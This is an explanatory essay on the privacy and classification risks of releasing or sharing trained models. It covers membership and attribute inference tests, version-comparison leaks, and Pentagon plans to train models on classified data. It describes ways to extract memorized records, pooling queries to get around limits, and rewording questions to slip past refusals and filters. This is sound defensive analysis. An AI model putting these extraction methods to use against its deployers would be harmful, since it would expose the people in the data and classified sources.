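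The guide covers only models that researchers train entirely on data inside the site. It leaves out a case that matters greatly for government agencies, in which an agency fine-tunes a public language model on its own files and outsiders can compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

### Testing a model by attacking it

*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents AI-SDC, a set of free tools for carrying out parts of this advice. One part checks a model's settings before training. The site keeps its limits, such as a minimum leaf size for trees or a maximum epsilon for neural networks trained with differential privacy, in a file that researchers can't change. A researcher who picks a risky setting gets a warning before spending days on a model that the site would reject. The tools also detect whether someone has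 changed the settings after training without retraining the model. A later version removes the training program's saved state from neural networks.

In the other part of the review, staff attack the finished model. Some of these attacks use membership inference, which tries to determine whether the model was trained on a given record. In the worst-case version, staff give an attack program the model's answers for many records and label the ones used in training. The program looks for differences between the two groups, and staff then test whether it can correctly label records that weren't in its examples. A real attacker would rarely have such good information, so if this attack fails, a similar attack by an outsider should fail too.

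The average result of such a test can hide serious leaks. Suppose the hospital's tree, with no minimum leaf size, is right about all 1,000 patients it learned from and about 750 of 1,000 patients whose records the site held back. An attacker who already knows whether each person was treated could guess that the patients the tree gets right were in the training data and the others were not. The attacker would be correct about all 1,000 training patients and 250 of the others, or 62.5 percent of the total. A reviewer might consider that close enough to the 50 percent expected from random guessing, even though the tree completely exposes the 54-year-old veterinarian.

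For this reason, Smith and colleagues argue that the risk to each person matters more than the average risk. They also include the strong membership attack described earlier, which requires training many extra models.

Another test looks for leaks of a single fact. Staff take a patient's record, remove one value, such as a diagnosis, and try every possible value in its place. If one of them makes the model clearly more confident than the others do, they guess that value. Otherwise they count the answer as "don't know". For a number such as income, a guess within 10 percent counts as correct. They do this for the training records and the held-back records, then calculate

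risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of held-back records guessed correctly

If the attack finds the right diagnosis for 120 of 1,000 training patients and 40 of 1,000 patients held back from training, the ratio is 12% / 4% = 3, so the model reveals much more about the patients it was trained on. If the attack found 120 in each group, the ratio would be 1, and the correct guesses would come from general medical knowledge. The tool treats any ratio above 1 as a leak, which is too strict for small differences, because 125 correct guesses against 120 could easily happen by chance.

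### What a passed test is worth

These tests are much better at finding unsafe models than at showing that a model is safe. Passing them shows only that these attacks failed, and someone may invent a better one next year, when the site can no longer recall the model. Smith and colleagues reply that their worst-case attack estimates an upper limit on the risk, because it gives the attacker more information than any outsider would have. This is only partly convincing, because the attack uses the model's answers and not its weights. It also looks for one pattern that separates training records from all others, so it can miss a person whose record affects the model in an unusual way.

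Checks on a model's training settings don't depend on predicting future attacks. A decision tree trained with a minimum of 10 people per leaf can't have a one-person leaf. For neural networks, the closest equivalent is training with differential privacy, which reduces accuracy.

Sites also have to decide what counts as passing a review, and their advisers disagree. Ritchie and colleagues explain that computer scientists usually measure how often an attack is right or wrong. Statisticians and the agencies that supply the data also worry that people may stop answering surveys if someone merely seems to have been identified in the results. A statistician could therefore reject a model that produces convincing but false medical histories, even if it passes a computer scientist's test.

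Another objection is that few sites have the necessary staff or computers. If the strongest attack needs 100 extra models and the original took a day to train, the test takes 100 days on the same machine. The same test on a large language model would be unaffordable. DARE UK suggests that sites charge researchers for the tests and hire outside experts for the most technical work. Ritchie and colleagues add that researchers ask to release models much less often than tables, so a site can spend more time on each one. These answers are reasonable for a hospital that releases two or three small models a year, but they don't make the strongest attacks affordable for large models.

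### Keeping the model inside

A site can also keep the model and release only some of what it produces. Researchers often need to publish only the model's accuracy figures, which reviewers can check like any other table. If a researcher also wants to release the model's predictions for 50 imaginary patients, reviewers can check those too, because the list is short and fixed.

A doctor who needs a prediction during an appointment can't wait six weeks for a review. The site could run the model on its own computers and let approved users send it questions, which keeps the weights secret and lets the site apply the controls described earlier. But users can extract memorized records, and several users could pool their answers to get around a limit on questions, so the model still needs testing.

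Keeping models inside the secure site also hinders science, because other researchers can't properly check a published result if they can't run the model. Smith and colleagues give this as a main reason for building tools to release models safely.

### What American centers allow

Under the American rules, nothing may leave a research data center without review, and that includes trained models. The rules are much less clear about what standards a trained model would have to meet. The methods handbook divides results into summary statistics, models, graphs, statements about sign and significance, and programs, and its rules for models are written for regressions. Researchers must give the number of people behind each reported coefficient, which they can't usefully do for the weights of a neural network.

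A request to release a neural network would therefore probably go to the Disclosure Review Board, which handles unusual methods and cases the standard rules don't cover. The model would also have to fall within the approved project, so the researcher should mention it in the proposal. The Board could borrow the British tests, but researchers have no published standard for judging in advance whether a model is likely to pass.

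Review at the Census Bureau has lagged behind its products before. The Bureau says its Microdata Review Panel, set up in 1981, looked only at microdata files. Galantucci, a data scientist at the Federal Maritime Commission, warns in the presentation *Securing Confidentiality in Machine Learning Models* that models can pose significant disclosure risks even when an agency uses them only internally.

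### New versions of the same model

Agencies retrain their models as new records arrive, and two versions can together reveal something that neither reveals alone. Suppose the hospital releases its tree in January with a minimum leaf size of 10. The leaf for veterinarians has 11 patients, none of whom was treated for alcohol dependence, so it predicts 0 percent. In June, the hospital adds its new patients and releases the tree again. The leaf now has 12 veterinarians and predicts 8 percent, or 1 in 12. Both trees meet the minimum leaf size, but anyone who has both, and knows that only one veterinarian became a patient that spring, learns that she was treated for alcohol dependence.

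The American rule on overlapping samples would catch this, because the two leaves differ by one person, which is below the minimum sample of three. The British tools have no such check. DARE UK's guide excludes comparisons between models, and the SACRO software didn't yet compare separate results. A site that releases several versions of a model needs both the British tests for models and the American rules for cumulative releases.

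A neural network has no leaf counts to subtract, so staff would have to test the two versions by attacking them together. They could measure how much more confident the June model is than the January model in its predictions for each patient added in between, then do the same for patients not used to train either model. A much larger increase for the added patients would suggest that an outsider could identify who was added. The site must keep the comparison patients out of the training data for every later version so that it can repeat the test fairly.

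The site needs to keep a log of every released model, recording which people's data it used, its settings and code, who received it, and which test attacks it withstood. The log should also include any tables released from the same records, since an attacker can combine them with the model. If every released version uses differential privacy, reviewers can also use the log to add up the privacy budget spent.

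Each project at the American centers keeps a tally that is a start on such a log, but it mainly covers that project's own results. FSRDC concedes that researchers may be unable to know about everything others have released from the same data. If two universities each trained a model on the same tax records, neither could be expected to compare the two models, so the agency that owns the records would have to keep the log.

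The agency should also repeat its tests when researchers publish better attacks. The Census Bureau keeps a finished project's files on its servers for two years and then moves them to tape, so it could restore an old model and test it again. If a model that the agency runs itself fails, staff can switch it off. If the weights are already public, a failed test comes too late to protect the people in the data, but the agency can still withhold a new version that would expose them further.

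## Classified data and users with different clearances

A research data center reviews results and models before they leave the site. A model trained on classified data may never leave, because its users also work inside the secure network. Many of those users, however, are cleared for only part of its training data. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning secure sites where AI companies could train such models.

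### The Pentagon's plan

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan under which companies such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Previously, commercial language models could read classified documents and answer questions about them, but did not learn from them. Training would take place in data centers accredited for classified work, using a copy of each model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using classified material, the Pentagon would test how well the models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

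The weights of a model trained on classified data could contain parts of that data, and owning the data doesn't determine who owns the weights. A company that took its trained copy away could take some of the secrets too, so the copy has to stay on the secure site whoever owns it.

Amaya and McDonald (2025) wrote in *Securing Sensitive AI*, an article for a federal contractor, that agencies were already training models on secret material such as intelligence images, sensor readings and operational records. A general-purpose language model carries more risk than a program that finds ships in photographs, because its users can ask it about anything.

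The Pentagon has since signed up more companies, and by May it had contracts to use models from seven firms on its classified systems, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which credits *The Wall Street Journal*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month that the agencies lacked adequate facilities for the newest AI chips. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos announced that they would put CoreWeave's AI systems inside sealed intelligence sites (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

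The contracts reveal little about training. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Agreements signed in July 2025 allow Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to receive test datasets and briefings on military missions to help them develop their technology. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI place engineers with military commands. The government blacked out the descriptions of tasks added later. No one had publicly confirmed by early December 2026 that a company had begun training on classified data, but so much is blacked out that the work could have started without the public knowing.

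### Rules still being written

The Department of Energy has a similar project, the Genesis Mission. The executive order that launched it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for scientific models trained on federal datasets and a shared computing platform to run them. The department must follow existing rules on classification and privacy, set strict procedures for outside partners who use its data and models, and vet everyone who seeks access. LawAI points out that the order cites no new or existing regulations. The order also has no rule about what a trained model may retain, what its answers may reveal, or how to classify either.

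The Department of Energy was still working on the details in April 2026. Its fact sheet *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* lists the security of data and models at different classification levels as something the team will deliver. Another sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, describes access controls and records of where data came from, both of which the team was still setting up. Staff need those records because the restrictions a model should carry depend on which documents went into it. According to *Genesis Mission Models Team*, staff will test models for robustness, scientific validity and safety, but the sheet does not mention tests for leaked training data.

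The Pentagon's rules are also incomplete. The 2026 defense act requires AI security standards that will become part of procurement contracts, according to Lawfare. It also requires, by June 2027, a framework for assessing models, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The framework must include security requirements, so it could include a test for leaks between users with different clearances.

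### Leaks to the public and leaks to colleagues

Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, sees little danger that a military model would release classified information to the public. The military would have its own separate versions, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Mehta worries more that the whole department might share one model, which could give people information they aren't cleared to see.

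A separate network keeps outsiders from sending the model any questions, so it protects every secret in the weights from them, including those that nobody knows the model has memorized. But two offices that use the same model send their questions to the same weights, so the agency has to rely on the model or a filter to withhold information that a user isn't cleared to see.

But the two risks are connected, because everyone who learns a secret might pass it on. Suppose each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. If 50 people know the secret, the chance that at least one of them passes it on is 0.5 percent. If a shared model reveals it to 50,000 people, the chance is over 99 percent.

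### What a model inherits from its sources

Someone with a Top Secret clearance may read a Top Secret report only if they also have a need-to-know and approval for any compartment it belongs to. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), former CIA analyst Brian Raymond gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and has no reason to read reports from secret agents about Chinese military technology. But if the agency trained an assistant on all its reports, that analyst could ask it for the real names of agents in Asia.

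A report inherits the restrictions of its sources, so one that draws on compartments A and B normally belongs to both, and a reader needs approval for both. If the writer produces a less restricted version, a reviewer can read it to check that the sensitive parts are gone.

Nobody can check a model's weights that way, so the cautious approach is to apply all the training data's restrictions to the weights and to every answer the model produces. Only people approved for all 20 compartments could then use a model trained on data from 20 compartments, even for tasks as simple as correcting spelling.

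Information compiled from unrestricted sources can also become restricted. Suppose an air base publishes a flight schedule, buys Arctic clothing for 400 people, advertises for a Norwegian interpreter and cancels all leave in early March. Each item is harmless on its own, but together they suggest where and when 400 soldiers will deploy. Officials could therefore classify the collection, a practice known as classification by compilation.

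A language model could draw a classified conclusion from entirely unclassified training data. A blog post from Canisius University compares this with older military software that drew conclusions from data. People wrote that software's rules, and the list was short enough to check that the software would not produce classified conclusions. A language model has no such list, and checking combinations of documents is impractical because just 1,000 documents form about 166 million groups of three.

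### Two compartments and three users

Suppose an agency has two compartments. Cedar holds reports from a spy in a foreign port, and Flint holds decoded radio messages. A Cedar report says that missiles will leave from pier 6 on the night of May 12. A Flint message orders a freighter, the *Marisol*, to pier 6 on the same night.

Three analysts have Top Secret clearances. Ames is approved for the Cedar compartment, Boyd for the Flint compartment, and Cole for both. Each asks which ship will carry the missiles. Only Cole may have the full answer, because it depends on both compartments.

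**One model trained on everything.** The agency fine-tunes a single model on all its reports, and everyone uses it. If the model has learned both facts and can connect them, all three analysts learn from it that the ship is the *Marisol*. Ames therefore learns a fact from Flint, even though the answer doesn't mention radio messages. Boyd learns about the missiles and might guess that the agency has a spy in the port.

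The model might not make the connection, and the *Hubble* models often failed to make similar ones. But an agency can't rely on such failures for security. If it applies the inheritance rule strictly, only Cole may use the model. If it also lets Ames and Boyd use it, it depends on refusals and filters, which often miss a secret when it is reworded.

**One model or module per compartment.** The agency could instead train a separate model for each compartment. A cheaper version starts with a general model, trained only on material that all its users may read, and adds a small module for each compartment. In a common technique called low-rank adaptation, training leaves the general model's weights alone and learns a correction to them:

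new weights = *W* + *BA*

*W* is one of the model's grids of weights, with *d* rows and *d* columns. *B* has *d* rows but only *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *d* columns. If *d* is 4,096 and *r* is 16, *W* has about 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* together have 131,072, less than 1 percent as many. The agency can easily store a module for every compartment and load only the ones a user is approved for.

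Ames gets the general model with the Cedar module, and learns that missiles will leave from pier 6. The Flint records did not affect any of the weights behind this answer, so Ames would have received exactly the same answer if the agency had deleted every Flint record before training. For Ames, Flint has differential privacy with an epsilon of zero, without any added noise. This holds only if staff keep the training runs separate. If they trained the Flint module on top of a model that already included Cedar, Boyd's answers could reveal Cedar's secrets.

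The modules do not enforce need-to-know inside a compartment. Ames needs the shipping report but not the spy's name, and might get both.

The agency can add both modules' corrections to the general model, but neither module learned from the other's records, and the two may interfere with each other. Cole could learn about the missiles and about the *Marisol* without the model connecting them, and that connection is the most useful part. The agency could train a joint module on both compartments for people with Cole's approvals. But 20 compartments have more than a million possible combinations, so it could do this only for the few that many people hold. A small compartment also provides little training data, and training on the same records several times makes memorization more likely. This matters if some of the compartment's members shouldn't see all of its records.

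**Retrieval after an access check.** The agency keeps the secrets in a searchable library instead of training a model on them. When Ames asks a question, the system looks up Ames's approvals, searches only the documents Ames may read, and passes the relevant ones to an ordinary language model, which uses them to write an answer. Systems like this often delete the question and answer when the session ends, according to German.

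The system has to check the user's access before the model receives any documents. OrangeSlices' *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* describes a design in which the model can't reach the stored documents, and a separate layer gives it only what the user is entitled to see. If the model read both reports and had instructions to keep Flint from Ames, the agency would again be relying on the model to refuse. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) warns that retrieval without such checks can cause security incidents.

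| Design | Ames (Cedar) | Boyd (Flint) | Cole (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on everything | May learn the ship's name, a leak from Flint | May learn about the missiles, a leak from Cedar | Full answer, if the model connects the reports |
| A module for each compartment | Missiles will leave from pier 6 | The *Marisol* will go to pier 6 | Both facts, perhaps without the connection |
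| Retrieval after an access check | Missiles will leave from pier 6 | The *Marisol* will go to pier 6 | Full answer, if the search finds both reports |

### The case for retrieval and its limits

Retrieval has practical advantages over training. The system can show which documents an answer came from, so it can mark Cole's answer as both Cedar and Flint. It can also enforce need-to-know inside a compartment by restricting individual documents. If Ames changes jobs, the agency can end access to Cedar the same day.

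Retrieval also makes changing suppliers easier, because the documents stay in the library when the model changes. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on how it could use the company's models. A Pentagon official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) said that about 90 percent of the department's classified systems had moved to other companies' models by September. If the Pentagon had trained Anthropic's models on classified documents, it would have had to lock up or destroy the old weights and train every replacement on the same material.

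But the access check works only if the documents are labeled correctly. If a clerk marks a Flint message as ordinary Secret, the system will give it to Ames. Such mistakes seem to be common. The Pentagon's August request for new classification software described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). In October, the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools for classification decisions, to start small within six months. Josh Wallin, a defense researcher, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mistakes but might also produce them faster.

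Retrieval doesn't solve the compilation problem either. Each of the air base's four notices would pass the access check, and the model could combine them for anyone who asked about deployments. Wallin raises a related concern that an adversary could combine many harmless releases of declassified material. Older disclosure rules failed in the same way in the brewery example, when they approved each total separately.

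The main drawback of retrieval is that the model doesn't learn from the secret records as a whole. Thousands of old Flint messages might show that a certain change in radio traffic usually comes two days before a missile shipment. A trained model could pick up that pattern, but a model that reads ten retrieved messages probably won't. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, describes the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." Several people who praise retrieval in that article, including Raymond, have built companies around it. Their argument about separation doesn't depend on trusting them, but they have less reason to discuss retrieval's limits.

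A mixed design would recover part of the loss. The agency could fine-tune a general model on material that all its users may read, so that it learns the agency's vocabulary and report formats, and use retrieval for everything in the compartments. If tests show that retrieval misses important patterns in a compartment, the agency could add a module for it. It would train a joint model only for a group approved for all the data in that model. This seems the best starting point because staff can correct a wrong label, but a mistake in training can put a secret permanently into the weights.

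### Census lessons that carry over

The Census Bureau learned that it had to account for everything it released from the same records. An agency with classified models needs a similar log of every model and module, the compartments its training data came from, and the people who used it. Using several suppliers makes the log longer, since each supplier's model is another product of the same classified data.

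The log has to track people as well as models. Suppose Ames works on Cedar for a year and then moves to Flint. No single answer crosses the boundary between the two, but Ames can now identify the ship by combining answers from both. Agencies have always had this problem with people who change jobs. A model makes it worse because Ames could ask about everything in Cedar in an afternoon, including reports the old job never required Ames to read.

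The agency can also attack its own product, which can be simpler than it was for the census. It can plant a canary in the Flint records, then have a tester with only Cedar access try to extract it. With separate modules or retrieval, the tester should never succeed, so a single success shows that the separation has failed. Canaries should be meaningless codes rather than invented ships, because an analyst might act on a false report.

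The agency also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the documents or the access rules. A safe retrieval system can start to leak if someone loads wrongly marked files.

### Secrets that belong to no single record

Other parts of the census approach fit classified data badly, because a fact about a group, which a statistical agency would publish, may itself be the secret. Suppose an army trains a model on 400 reports of missile tests, and the model learns that the guidance system often fails below −20°C. Removing any one report would not change this conclusion, so the leave-one-out standard treats it as ordinary statistical knowledge, like the link between smoking and cancer, even though an enemy could use it to decide when to attack.

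Differential privacy has the same limitation, since its guarantee weakens with every record that contains the secret. It is better to compare models trained with and without everything about one secret, or a whole compartment. The agency can train one model with Flint and one without it, and ask both the same questions. If only the first gives the right answers, Flint is probably the source. Training one extra model per compartment takes far less computing than training one per record, but it doesn't help with secrets that nobody has thought to list.

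Agencies also need a much lower leak rate. Statisticians can reasonably accept a small risk to each person in exchange for useful data, but one leaked name could get a spy killed. If testers ask a shared model 3,000 questions and find no leak, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, because a model with that rate has a 5 percent chance of passing the test. If staff ask 100,000 questions a day, that rate would mean 100 leaks a day. The testers would need about 3 million answers without a leak to rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, and a spy might still ask questions they hadn't thought of. Keeping Flint out of the weights that Ames uses makes this estimate unnecessary.

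### A state as the attacker

A foreign intelligence service has more time and money than someone trying to identify a neighbor in census tables. It can recruit a clerk with a low clearance to question the model for years, or try to steal the weights. According to Lawfare, the defense act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on preventing other states from stealing advanced AI.

A state may also be able to check the answers, which most outsiders can't do with census or medical data. Suppose a model correctly gives the maximum depth of another country's newest submarine. That country already knows the figure, but it learns that the Americans know it too. If only 12 engineers had access to the figure, it has a short list of suspects. Such an attacker can do as much damage with membership inference as with extraction, because evidence that a certain document was in the training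 data shows that someone obtained it. Even a refusal can help the attacker, if the model refuses questions about the real figure but answers questions about wrong ones.

### Tests that nobody outside can see

Public debate over the census attack led the Bureau's researchers to answer their critics with more informative figures. An agency that extracts secrets from its own model can't publish the result or even say which questions worked, so the staff who built the model may be the only people who judge whether it is safe.

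Secrecy can keep a weak method in use for a long time, as it did with census swapping. An intelligence agency could have its models tested by a second team that has the necessary clearances but a different chain of command. That would be better than no outside criticism, though the team would be small and still part of the government.

The testing method can be public even if the results are secret. The Pentagon's planned trial on unclassified data could test for leaks as well as performance. The Pentagon could divide satellite images and shipping records into two pretend compartments, build all three designs, and have testers with access to one compartment try to obtain facts from the other. Before any company trains a model on classified data, outside researchers could examine the published data and results and look for attacks that the Pentagon had missed.
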